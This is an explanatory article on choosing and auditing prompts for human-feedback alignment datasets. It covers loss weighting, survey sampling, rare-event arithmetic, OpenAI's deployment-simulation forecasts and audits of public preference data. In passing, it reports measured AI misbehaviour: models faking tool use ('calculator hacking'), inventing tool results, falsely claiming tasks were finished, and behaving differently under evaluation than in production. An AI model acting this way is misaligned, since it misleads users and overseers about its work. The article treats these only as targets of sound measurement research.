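# Sampling Prompts for Alignment Feedback Datasets

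## How the choice of prompts decides what human feedback covers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits goals that nobody can write down as an exact rule, such as answering helpfully or refusing a dangerous request with tact. Developers use it to turn large language models, which on their own only continue text, into assistants that answer questions and follow instructions.

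Each judgment concerns a response to one prompt. The prompt is everything in the model's input before it responds: the user's message, any earlier turns of the conversation, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service) and the definitions of any tools the model can call. A popular assistant receives far more prompts than people could judge, so developers use a sample. Their choice of sample determines which situations humans oversee during training.

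### From prompts to a trained assistant

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team began with a pretrained language model, about 40 labellers and a distribution of prompts on which they wanted the model to behave well. Labellers first wrote example answers to prompts from a set of about 13,000, and the model learned to imitate them. The model then produced several responses to each prompt in a second set of 33,000, and labellers ranked the responses from best to worst. Rankings like these make up a preference dataset, which contains prompts, two or more responses to each, and a judgment of which is better. The team used theirs to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response to any prompt.

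The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The assistant responded, the reward model scored the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the assistant towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting model.

Prompts therefore enter at several points, and a gap has a different effect at each. If a situation is missing from the ranked prompts but present in the final set, the assistant trains on reward model scores that no human judgment in that situation has checked. If the final set lacks the situation too, this stage neither rewards nor penalises any response there, and the assistant's behaviour depends on what carries over from other prompts. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, leaves out the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, so it uses only the prompts in the preference dataset.

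Alignment training has changed a lot since 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Some developers now train a set of specialist models and merge them into one, and AI judges often replace human ones. All of these stages still use prompts that someone chose or generated, and Lambert writes that prompts "dictate the training distribution of topics for the model".

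### The loss as an average over prompts

The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a number, r(x, y). To learn these numbers from comparisons, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of pairwise contests. It converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

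Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives about 95%. The loss on a comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the judge's choice. The loss is 0.69 if the scores tie, 0.05 if the chosen response leads by 3 points, and 3.05 if it trails by 3.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters, θ, until the average loss over the dataset is as small as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey subtitled *A Statistical Perspective* that shares only its main title with Lambert's book, write this average as a sum over n comparisons. Grouping the comparisons by prompt brings out the part that sampling plays:

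L(θ) = Σ q(x) · ℓ(x, θ), with the sum running over all possible prompts x

Here ℓ(x, θ) is the average loss over comparisons on prompt x. The weight q(x) is the feedback distribution, the share of the judged sample that falls on x. Each training step follows the gradient of L, which is the sum of the gradients of ℓ weighted by q(x).

A prompt with q(x) = 0 therefore adds nothing to the loss or to any training step. The reward model could score the worst possible response to it above the best without raising L. Scores for such a prompt still change during training, because all prompts share the same parameters, but no term in the loss corrects them if they get worse. They may well improve. For example, InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages although more than 96% of its data was English.

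Including a situation very rarely is only slightly better than leaving it out. Suppose a situation appears in two of 20,000 judged prompts, giving it a weight of 0.0001, and the reward model scores the chosen response 3 points below the rejected one both times. Together, the two errors add 0.0003 to the average loss. Training can lower the average by the same amount by reducing the loss on each of the other 19,998 prompts by 0.0003. A flexible enough model might fit all the comparisons at once, but the two labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons.

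The usual quality check would not detect the error either. Developers test a reward model on comparisons held back from training, which normally come from the same feedback distribution and have the same gaps. Ouyang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 72.4%, give or take 0.4 points, in predicting the preferences of labellers whose judgments the model had trained on. Two wrong answers in 20,000 change accuracy by 0.01 points, far less than that margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can have high held-out accuracy and still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts.

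Collecting more judgments on the same prompts does not broaden the range of prompts covered. InstructGPT's labellers ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Those comparisons were so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them together as separate data points. The team instead kept all the comparisons from each prompt together and averaged their loss. The number of prompts is therefore a better measure of a dataset's coverage than the reported number of comparisons, which can be several times larger.

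### An invented log and the terms of survey sampling

The terms that survey statisticians use to describe learning about a large population from a small sample also apply to prompts. The population is the prompts that the model receives in use, and p(x), the deployment distribution, gives the frequency of each. The sampling frame is the list or source from which researchers draw prompts. It may omit part of the population. InstructGPT's frame, for example, left out the traffic of customers who ran the model inside their own products. Coverage is the degree to which the feedback distribution q(x) includes the situations that occur or matter in deployment.

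Suppose a developer has a log of 10,000,000 prompts and can afford 20,000 labels, each a single comparison on a single prompt. The log divides into four strata, the survey term for non-overlapping groups that together make up the frame. A proportional sample takes the same fraction of each stratum.

| Stratum | Prompts in the log | Share of the log | Labels in a proportional sample |
|---|---|---|---|
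| Ordinary requests | 9,700,000 | 97% | 19,400 |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | 294,000 | 2.94% | 588 |
| Acute crises | 5,000 | 0.05% | 10 |
| Agent tasks with irreversible actions | 1,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

In an agent task, the model uses tools over several steps, for example to edit files or send messages, instead of only replying with text.

Every prompt in this sample has the same inclusion probability, or chance of entering the sample, of 1 in 500 (20,000 out of 10,000,000). Its design weight is one divided by that probability, so each sampled prompt represents 500 in the log. The developer can also sample some groups at a higher rate than others. Labelling 500 of the 5,000 crisis prompts would raise their inclusion probability to 1 in 10 and lower their design weight to 10. Giving a group a larger share of the sample than it has in the population is called oversampling, and the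 developer can correct for it by using the design weights when estimating figures for the whole log.

### The chance of missing a situation

A developer can draw a proportional sample only if they already know which stratum each prompt belongs to. Otherwise, the simplest method is to draw at random from the whole log, but a random draw may miss a rare situation.

If a situation makes up a fraction p of the prompts, one random draw misses it with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of at least one example, the developer needs (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p.

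| Frequency p | Expected number in 20,000 draws | Chance that 20,000 draws miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | practically zero | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 2 in a billion | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 98% | 3,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.002 | 99.8% | 30,000,000 |

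The agent tasks in the invented log are in the third row, and roughly one random sample in seven would contain none of them. Crises, at 1 in 2,000, would almost certainly appear, but "acute crisis" is a broad label. If a tenth of crises involve a child, those cases have a frequency of 1 in 20,000, and 37% of random samples would contain none of them. More situations fall into the lower rows when a designer describes them more finely.

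These figures are optimistic because they assume independent draws, whereas in real logs one customer may send thousands of near-identical prompts. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening and accepted at most 200 from any one user. Also, 3/p draws are only enough for a good chance of a single example. Getting an average of 100 agent tasks would take a million random draws, fifty times the budget.

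Drug safety researchers use the same arithmetic in reverse, under the name "rule of three". If a trial with n patients shows no case of some side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for weighing such evidence, stresses that a drug may still have a side effect that did not appear in a trial. Similarly, if a sample of 20,000 prompts contains no example of some situation, its frequency could still be as high as 1 in 6,700, or about 1,500 cases in the invented log. The approximation fails for very small samples. By the exact formula, ten good responses to ten sampled crises are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and two good responses to two agent tasks with a rate of up to 78%.

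Even much larger samples can miss behaviour that is rare enough. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations with a new model and counts the bad responses. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI also says that a run of a million samples is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. By the formula above, such a run would miss it about 90% of the time.

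### Rarity and stakes

This arithmetic does not account for harm. A high-stakes prompt is one where a single bad response can do serious or irreversible damage, however rarely the prompt occurs. A rare prompt is not necessarily high-stakes. For example, few people ask for a sonnet in Faroese, and a bad one does no harm. Some high-stakes prompts are common, such as questions about medicines where a wrong answer could be dangerous.

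The two sometimes coincide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The first figure equals the share of crises in the invented log, although not every such message comes from someone in acute danger. OpenAI cautions that at such low frequencies, small differences in measurement can change the numbers substantially.

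The evidence for agents is less direct. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which usually does little harm, so the share of high-stakes actions is probably smaller. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions. The paper counted individual tool calls, of which one task may contain hundreds, and does not estimate how many prompts start a dangerous task.

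Average performance across prompts is a reasonable target when stakes are low. If the assistant handles some kind of request badly, the developer can collect new judgments on those requests and retrain before the small losses add up. A bad response to a high-stakes prompt may do its damage before the developer can retrain, so the assistant has to get the response right the first time.

Suppose the assistant in the invented log fails equally often in every stratum. Ordinary requests outnumber agent tasks by 9,700 to 1, so if one bad agent action does 9,700 times as much harm as one bad ordinary answer, failures in the two strata cause the same total harm. That ratio is plausible if the bad action deletes a company database and the bad answer is a clumsy paragraph. The proportional sample still gives ordinary requests 19,400 labels and agent tasks only 2.

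## Choosing the population and the source of prompts

Two labels are too few for training an assistant on dangerous agent tasks, but the proportional sample could still suit another purpose. A developer may want prompts for training, for estimating how often the assistant fails in use, or for stress-testing it where failure would be serious. One sample rarely serves all three purposes well, so developers should decide on the purpose before choosing a source.

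### Why one sample rarely serves every purpose

The proportional sample from the invented log works well for estimation. Suppose judges review 20,000 responses and find 1% unacceptable. Every prompt had the same chance of selection, so 1% is also the best estimate for the whole log, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points.

Such a sample is much less useful for stress-testing, as Ouyang and colleagues found with InstructGPT in 2022. Their labellers recorded whether responses to customers' prompts contained violence, gave harmful advice and so on, but these problems were too rare to reveal significant differences between models. To compare toxicity, they used RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set, and sampled its prompts evenly across levels of toxicity so that the most toxic ones were well represented.

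Failure rates from a stress test are a poor guide to failure rates in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives both rates for several models. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. On these prompts, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe responses about self-harm 4.7% of the time. In ordinary use the rate was 5 per 100,000 responses, about 940 times lower. No single factor converts one rate into the other, because the ratio varies by category. For hate it was about 120, and for extremism the challenging prompts produced no failures, although ordinary use did.

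OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a newer model, also warns that error rates on deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average traffic. The same seems to hold for agents. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models and found that all had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations.

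A training sample needs enough examples of each situation in which human judgments could improve the assistant, and how often each situation occurs matters less. A developer might label hundreds of crisis prompts and skip thousands of similar recipe requests. Design weights make it possible to reuse such a sample for estimation, but the estimates are less precise. Suppose crises make up 0.05% of the log but receive half of the 20,000 labels, and the assistant fails on 20% of crises and 1% of everything else. The raw failure rate in the sample is 10.5%, while the rate in the log is 1.01%. Weighting recovers the right figure, but only 10,000 labels cover the other 99.95% of the log, so the margin of error is about 40% larger than it would be with a simple random sample of 20,000.

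Weighting also requires known inclusion probabilities, which don't exist for prompts that red-teamers invented or that were collected because somebody happened to complain about them. A prompt used in training is also a poor test of how the assistant handles new ones. Ouyang and colleagues therefore split their data by user, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

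OpenAI now treats fixed evaluations for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing as separate tasks (*How we measure alignment*, 2026).

### Frame error

Developers can sample only from the prompts they have or can get, which survey statisticians call the sampling frame. They call a mismatch between the frame and the population "frame error". The frame may omit part of the population (undercoverage) or include items that do not belong, such as duplicates and employees' test messages.

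The size of the error from undercoverage depends on how much is missing and how different it is. If a share W of the population is missing, and the assistant fails at rate R_c on covered prompts and R_m on missing ones, then

error = R_c − [(1 − W) · R_c + W · R_m] = W · (R_c − R_m)

Suppose the invented log leaves out business customers, who send another 2,500,000 prompts, or 20% of the enlarged population. If the assistant fails on 1% of logged prompts and 4% of business prompts, its true failure rate is 1.6%, but a sample from the log will give an estimate of about 1%. That error of 0.6 points is more than four times the margin of error for 20,000 labels, and labeling more prompts from the log would reduce the margin of error without correcting the missing 0.6 points.

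Leaving out prompts has little effect on an estimate if the missing prompts are few or resemble the rest. For training, leaving out even a few prompts can be a serious problem if some of them are high-stakes.

### What each source omits

| Source | People it tends to miss | Prompts it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Production logs | Those who refuse data use, and future customers | Traffic from excluded products, and tasks the current model cannot do |
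| Paid writers | Those who do not take on such work | Needs that arise in the middle of real work or a real emergency |
| Volunteers | Those who would not share their chats | Sensitive conversations, and uses of tools the free service lacks |
| Scraped posts and chats | Those who do not post in public | Private questions, system prompts and tool definitions |
| Benchmarks | Most ordinary users | Open-ended requests that are hard to grade automatically |

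Production logs are closest to the deployment distribution, but drawing from them still involves choices. For InstructGPT, an early example, OpenAI took prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers could try its models, and repeatedly notified those customers that it might train on their data.

The team's cap of 200 prompts per user changes what the sample represents. A user who sent 200 prompts could have all of them accepted, but a user who sent 10,000 could have at most 2% accepted. If the team chose among the 10,000 at random, any estimate for the full log would need to give each of the heavy user's prompts 50 times the design weight of each of the light user's. For training, the cap makes sense without weights because it stops a few customers from dominating the data.

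Removing prompts that share a long opening has a similar effect, because a template that a customer ran thousands of times may count only once. But many prompts to a single product now open with the same long system prompt and tool definitions, so this filter could delete almost all of them. Developers would have to compare the users' own messages instead.

Logs also reflect the product they come from. When OpenAI started work on InstructGPT, customers rarely sent its predecessor, GPT-3, plain instructions, so the logs held few of the prompts that the new model was meant to handle. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to write some. Labellers invented arbitrary tasks and wrote instructions with several worked examples. They also wrote prompts to match the uses that people had described when applying for access, so at least the topics of these prompts came from prospective customers.

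Paid writers can produce whatever a designer asks for, which makes the wording of the request important. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested this directly. In late 2023 they paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models and rate the responses. Each participant was to hold two conversations of each of three types:

- Unguided: about anything at all.
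- Values guided: about something important to the participant or that represented their values.
- Controversy guided: about something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree.

The instructions changed the topics participants chose. Unguided conversations leaned towards recipes, travel and popular culture. When asked to discuss values, participants talked more about relationships, job searches and religion, and when asked to discuss something controversial, they talked more about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Participants' backgrounds also had some influence. The team tested for links between identity and topic with the conversation type held constant, and 11% of these links were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

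Topics in turn affected which model seemed best. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. A developer's choice of model could therefore have depended on which type of conversation they collected. PRISM covers contested values far better than an ordinary log would, but its participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

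Volunteers and public websites cost less. Kirk and colleagues note that the expense of collecting feedback encourages researchers to scrape preferences from sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow. People write the questions on these sites for other people, usually in public, so the questions provide little evidence of how someone continues a private conversation with an assistant. Kirk and colleagues also say that several public chat collections have a narrow user base and contain mostly coding and similar tasks.

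Benchmarks are the cheapest source of prompts, but their prompts can differ from what users ask for, and Ouyang and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch. Many public language benchmarks consist of classification and question answering because computers can grade the answers. Those uses made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers did, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The team trained one GPT-3 model on each of two benchmark collections, FLAN and T0, using roughly a million examples from each. They compared these models with a baseline trained on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred the FLAN model's outputs to the baseline's only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's only 26.8% of the time. All three models had learned by imitating example answers, so the difference is probably due in large part to the choice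 of prompts, though the quality of the answers may also have contributed.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

How well can a sample of past traffic predict what a new model will do? OpenAI tested this with the replay method mentioned earlier, which it calls deployment simulation and published in June 2026. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model.
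2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message. This is the prefix. Discard everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Search the responses automatically for unfamiliar kinds of failure, and add any to the list of known ones.
5. Grade the responses for each failure on the list. The share that fail is the forecast.
6. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

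Because the sample is drawn from individual messages, a conversation with 20 user messages has 20 times as many chances of selection as a conversation with one. This suits a forecast of failures per response, but it would give long conversations too much weight in a forecast of how many users encounter a failure.

The 1.3 million conversations came from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and nine concerned behaviour such as inventing a tool's results. An earlier model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

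The sampling frame covered only ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and only the "Thinking" versions of the models. The team excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from the API (the interface through which other companies build on the models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Conversations with attached files were also missing, for technical reasons. The frame therefore left out many professional and agentic uses. The check after release used the same filtered traffic, so it could not detect errors caused by these exclusions, even if the forecasts were perfect.

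#### Predicting the direction of change

Within that frame, the method predicted well whether a failure would become more or less common. The comparison with challenging prompts covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

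The larger gap comes from only five cases, three of them about extremism. Every model had a failure rate of zero on the challenging prompts for extremism, so these prompts predicted no change and were marked wrong each time. Without extremism, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. The challenging prompts could not detect a change in extremism, which is still a real weakness, but the evidence for a general advantage is weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

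#### Predicting the rates

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across its forecasts. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast of 15 or 6.67 in 100,000 is off by 1.5-fold.

A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will fail as often as the current one. The simulation did not significantly outperform this baseline for GPT-5.4. It had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). Williams and colleagues point out that it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in only 3 of the other 9. This result is less impressive because the baseline was, by definition, wrong by at least 1.5-fold in those 11 categories, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be.

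For estimated rates, the simulation did better than challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The authors say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered in its summary, although some came after the release. The team filed forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April. The new forecasts were still blind to the outcome, because nobody on the team looked at the production results until the following day.

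The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11 per 100,000, would have been a much closer estimate.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4 itself, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulated environment, including the tools, rather than the prompts. They also isolated the effect of the prompts by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated failures on its own prefixes with those on GPT-5.2's. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Conversations with the previous model were therefore a decent substitute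 for conversations with the new one, at least within ChatGPT and across modest upgrades.

Such a substitute is harder to find for agents. In September 2026, OpenAI described a simulation that compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The sampling frame was employees' tasks that used at least one tool and had files the team could reconstruct. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI presents the result mainly as a signal about internal risk, because outside customers use the agent differently.

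### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers have no access to a company's logs. The nearest public equivalent is WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations come from people who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT.

Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last response. Forecasts from these conversations differed from real ChatGPT traffic by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So chats that people volunteered two or three years earlier gave a usable but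 rough estimate of current traffic.

The companion blog post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports larger errors of 3.6-fold when the grader could read the model's private reasoning and 4.0-fold when it could not, as would be the case for most outsiders. These figures cover only misaligned behaviour, for which the paper gives 2.5-fold with the reasoning and 3.1-fold without. The paper's 2.44-fold figure covers all its categories, so it is not the right comparison. Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences to the models they added, GPT-5 and the older o3, which brought the total to five. The lists of failures also differ slightly, as the blog post has 19 categories, including biological risk, and leaves out two of the paper's 20.

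WildChat worked worst for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate most with agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report raw errors about 37 times as large there as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold, because these six are among only eight categories of misaligned behaviour and a fold error cannot be below 1. The two figures must come from different calculations, but the post does not explain the difference. Errors were also significantly larger for the agentic categories on a second measure that allows for the noise in rare events, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

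The weakness arises because few of the WildChat conversations in the sample resembled a long task with tools. About two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even this test's benchmark was ChatGPT traffic, which contains far fewer agentic conversations than Codex traffic. Nobody has yet shown that WildChat can predict failures in a coding agent, and the study did not examine whether WildChat prompts make good training data.

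### Time window and drift

A log's start and end dates are also part of the sampling frame. A long window contains more rare situations and averages out seasonal changes, such as those caused by the school year, but a short, recent window better matches what people are asking now.

Williams and colleagues used long windows. For GPT-5.4, they used conversations from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 to predict failures in the second half of March, so the prompts were roughly six to fifteen weeks old. They later concluded that the most recent data might have been better. A model's failure rates often varied more from week to week while it was in use than they changed at the next release, but in the categories with the greatest variation, the change at release was larger. OpenAI also changed system prompts during these periods, so changes in usage may not explain all of the weekly variation.

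The best time window depends on the purpose of the sample. Suppose the invented log covers ten weeks. Its last two weeks hold about 2,000,000 prompts, plenty for estimating the rate of common failures, but only about 200 agent tasks with irreversible actions. A developer could estimate current rates from those two weeks and search all ten for tasks with irreversible actions to train on. An old request to delete a database is still a good training prompt if the tools and the correct response have not changed.

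People send different prompts once a product can do more, as OpenAI found when customers moved from GPT-3 to models that followed instructions. No choice of window can fix this kind of drift. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show the method would keep working after a sudden jump in a model's abilities. If a developer plans to let an assistant make payments next month, past traffic will contain few realistic payment requests, however far back the log goes. The first ones will have to come from writers or a small trial release.

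## Auditing what existing preference datasets cover

Before paying for new prompts, a developer should find out which situations existing preference datasets cover. Several large datasets are public. Their documentation usually lists the sources of the prompts but rarely gives the number that involve a medical emergency or an agent with access to someone's files, so someone has to sort the prompts into categories and count them.

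### The audit procedure

An audit has five steps:

1. Define the categories, with rules for borderline cases, and check that several people apply them in the same way.
2. Have a classifier, often a language model, label every prompt in the dataset.
3. Draw a random subsample and label it by hand, without looking at the classifier's answers.
4. Use the hand labels to estimate the classifier's error rates, and correct the count for each category.
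5. If a category has no hits, calculate an upper limit on its share instead of reporting zero.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) built a list of human values from philosophy journals to identify which ones appear in preference data. Five annotators then labelled the same 200 items and compared results before dividing up the rest. Their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

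High agreement between annotators means the category definitions are clear, but they may still be the wrong ones for the purpose. Annotators could all agree that "How much paracetamol is too much?" is a request for information, but an audit using that category would not show how many prompts might involve an overdose.

### Correcting the counts

A classifier can miss prompts that belong to a category and flag prompts that don't. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of the category's real members that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of all other prompts that it correctly leaves alone. If the category's true share is θ, the share of prompts that the classifier flags is

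p = Se · θ + (1 − Sp) · (1 − θ)

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, an epidemiological formula from 1978 that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models used as judges:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a dataset has 40,000 prompts and the classifier flags 2,800 of them, or 7%, as requests for professional advice. The auditor labels 500 random prompts by hand. Twenty of them really are requests for professional advice, and the classifier flagged 16 of those, so Se is 80%. It correctly left alone 466 of the other 480, so Sp is 97.1%. The corrected share is

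θ = (0.07 + 0.971 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.971 − 1) ≈ 5.3%

That is about 2,100 prompts. Roughly 1,100 of the 2,800 flags were false alarms, and the classifier missed about 420 real cases.

Corrections can be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model found signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of 2,977 UK police incident logs, but the corrected figure was 22.9%. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, and there the errors nearly cancelled out, so the correction only moved the estimate from 26.1% to 26.5%.

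The corrected share is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. In the invented example, 466 correct answers out of 480 are compatible with a specificity from about 95.1% to 98.4%, which alone allows a corrected share between 2.8% and 6.9%. Sensitivity is even less certain because it is estimated from only 20 prompts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

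The same paper considers an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the hand labels:

θ = share in the hand-labelled sample + λ · (share flagged in the full dataset − share flagged in the sample)

The auditor chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the example, the hand-labelled share is 4%, and the classifier flagged 7% of the dataset and 6% of the sample. With λ = 1, the estimate is 5%.

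Auditors should measure a classifier's error rates on the dataset they are auditing, because one that works well on tidy benchmark questions may do much worse on rambling messages from real users. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends using the same sampling design and weighting for the hand-checked items as for the main estimate. Otherwise, the correction for classifier errors can be wrong when some kinds of content are harder to classify than others.

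#### Rare categories and categories with no hits

Correction works poorly for rare categories. Suppose 20 of the 40,000 prompts, or 0.05%, come from people in crisis. Even a classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 40 others, twice the number of real cases. To correct for these errors, the auditor would need to know the specificity to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, which could require labeling tens of thousands of prompts by hand.

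It is easier to check all the flagged prompts, since there are few, and then sample the unflagged ones for missed cases. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used a version of this method to find mentions of pregnancy in 5,018,079 Texas police car crash reports. A search for relevant words flagged 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333. The team also ran the model on 499,306 of the remaining reports to estimate how many the search had missed, and people checked a sample of the model's answers. The final estimate was 5,467 reports, about 1 in 900, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577. A single classifier with 99.9% specificity would have raised about 5,000 false alarms on the same reports.

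A category with no examples among 500 hand-checked prompts could still make up to about 0.6% of the dataset, or 240 of its 40,000 prompts. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of about 3/n when a sample of n prompts contains no examples.

The limit is higher if a classifier did the checking, because it may have missed some prompts in the category. If the classifier's sensitivity is Se, the limit becomes about 3/(n · Se). For 20,000 prompts and a sensitivity of 20%, the category's share could be as high as 1 in 1,300, rather than 1 in 6,700. An auditor with no examples of a category cannot measure the classifier's sensitivity to it. The auditor can estimate it by writing some examples and counting how many the classifier flags, though real ones may be harder to recognise. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that detected only about a fifth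 of the defect patterns in a company's transaction agents and flagged nothing in one batch. The paper concludes that a rate near zero from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate.

### Five open datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five public datasets that developers use for direct preference optimisation. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, assigned each prompt to one of 12 kinds of task. Four of the datasets are general:

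| | TuluDPO | UltraFeedback | ORPO | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 272,898 pairs | over 60,000 prompts | 44,218 pairs | 10,681 prompts |
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| Maths | 16.7% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Coding and debugging | 12.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Creative writing | 9.8% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning | 9.1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Advice seeking | 3.1% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
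| All other tasks | 10.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% | 21.8% |

The fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, has over 55,000 pairs and consists entirely of coding tasks.

These percentages are the model's raw labels, not corrected for misclassification. The datasets also overlap, so similar shares in two of them are not always independent evidence. For example, TuluDPO includes prompts from UltraFeedback, which took some of its prompts from FLAN, the benchmark collection that proved a poor match for what InstructGPT's customers wanted.

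HelpSteer has the largest share of advice-seeking prompts, but only about 730 of them. TuluDPO has nearly 8,500, though they make up only 3.1% of its prompts. TuluDPO is therefore much more useful for training on advice, if its advice prompts are as varied and well labelled as HelpSteer's.

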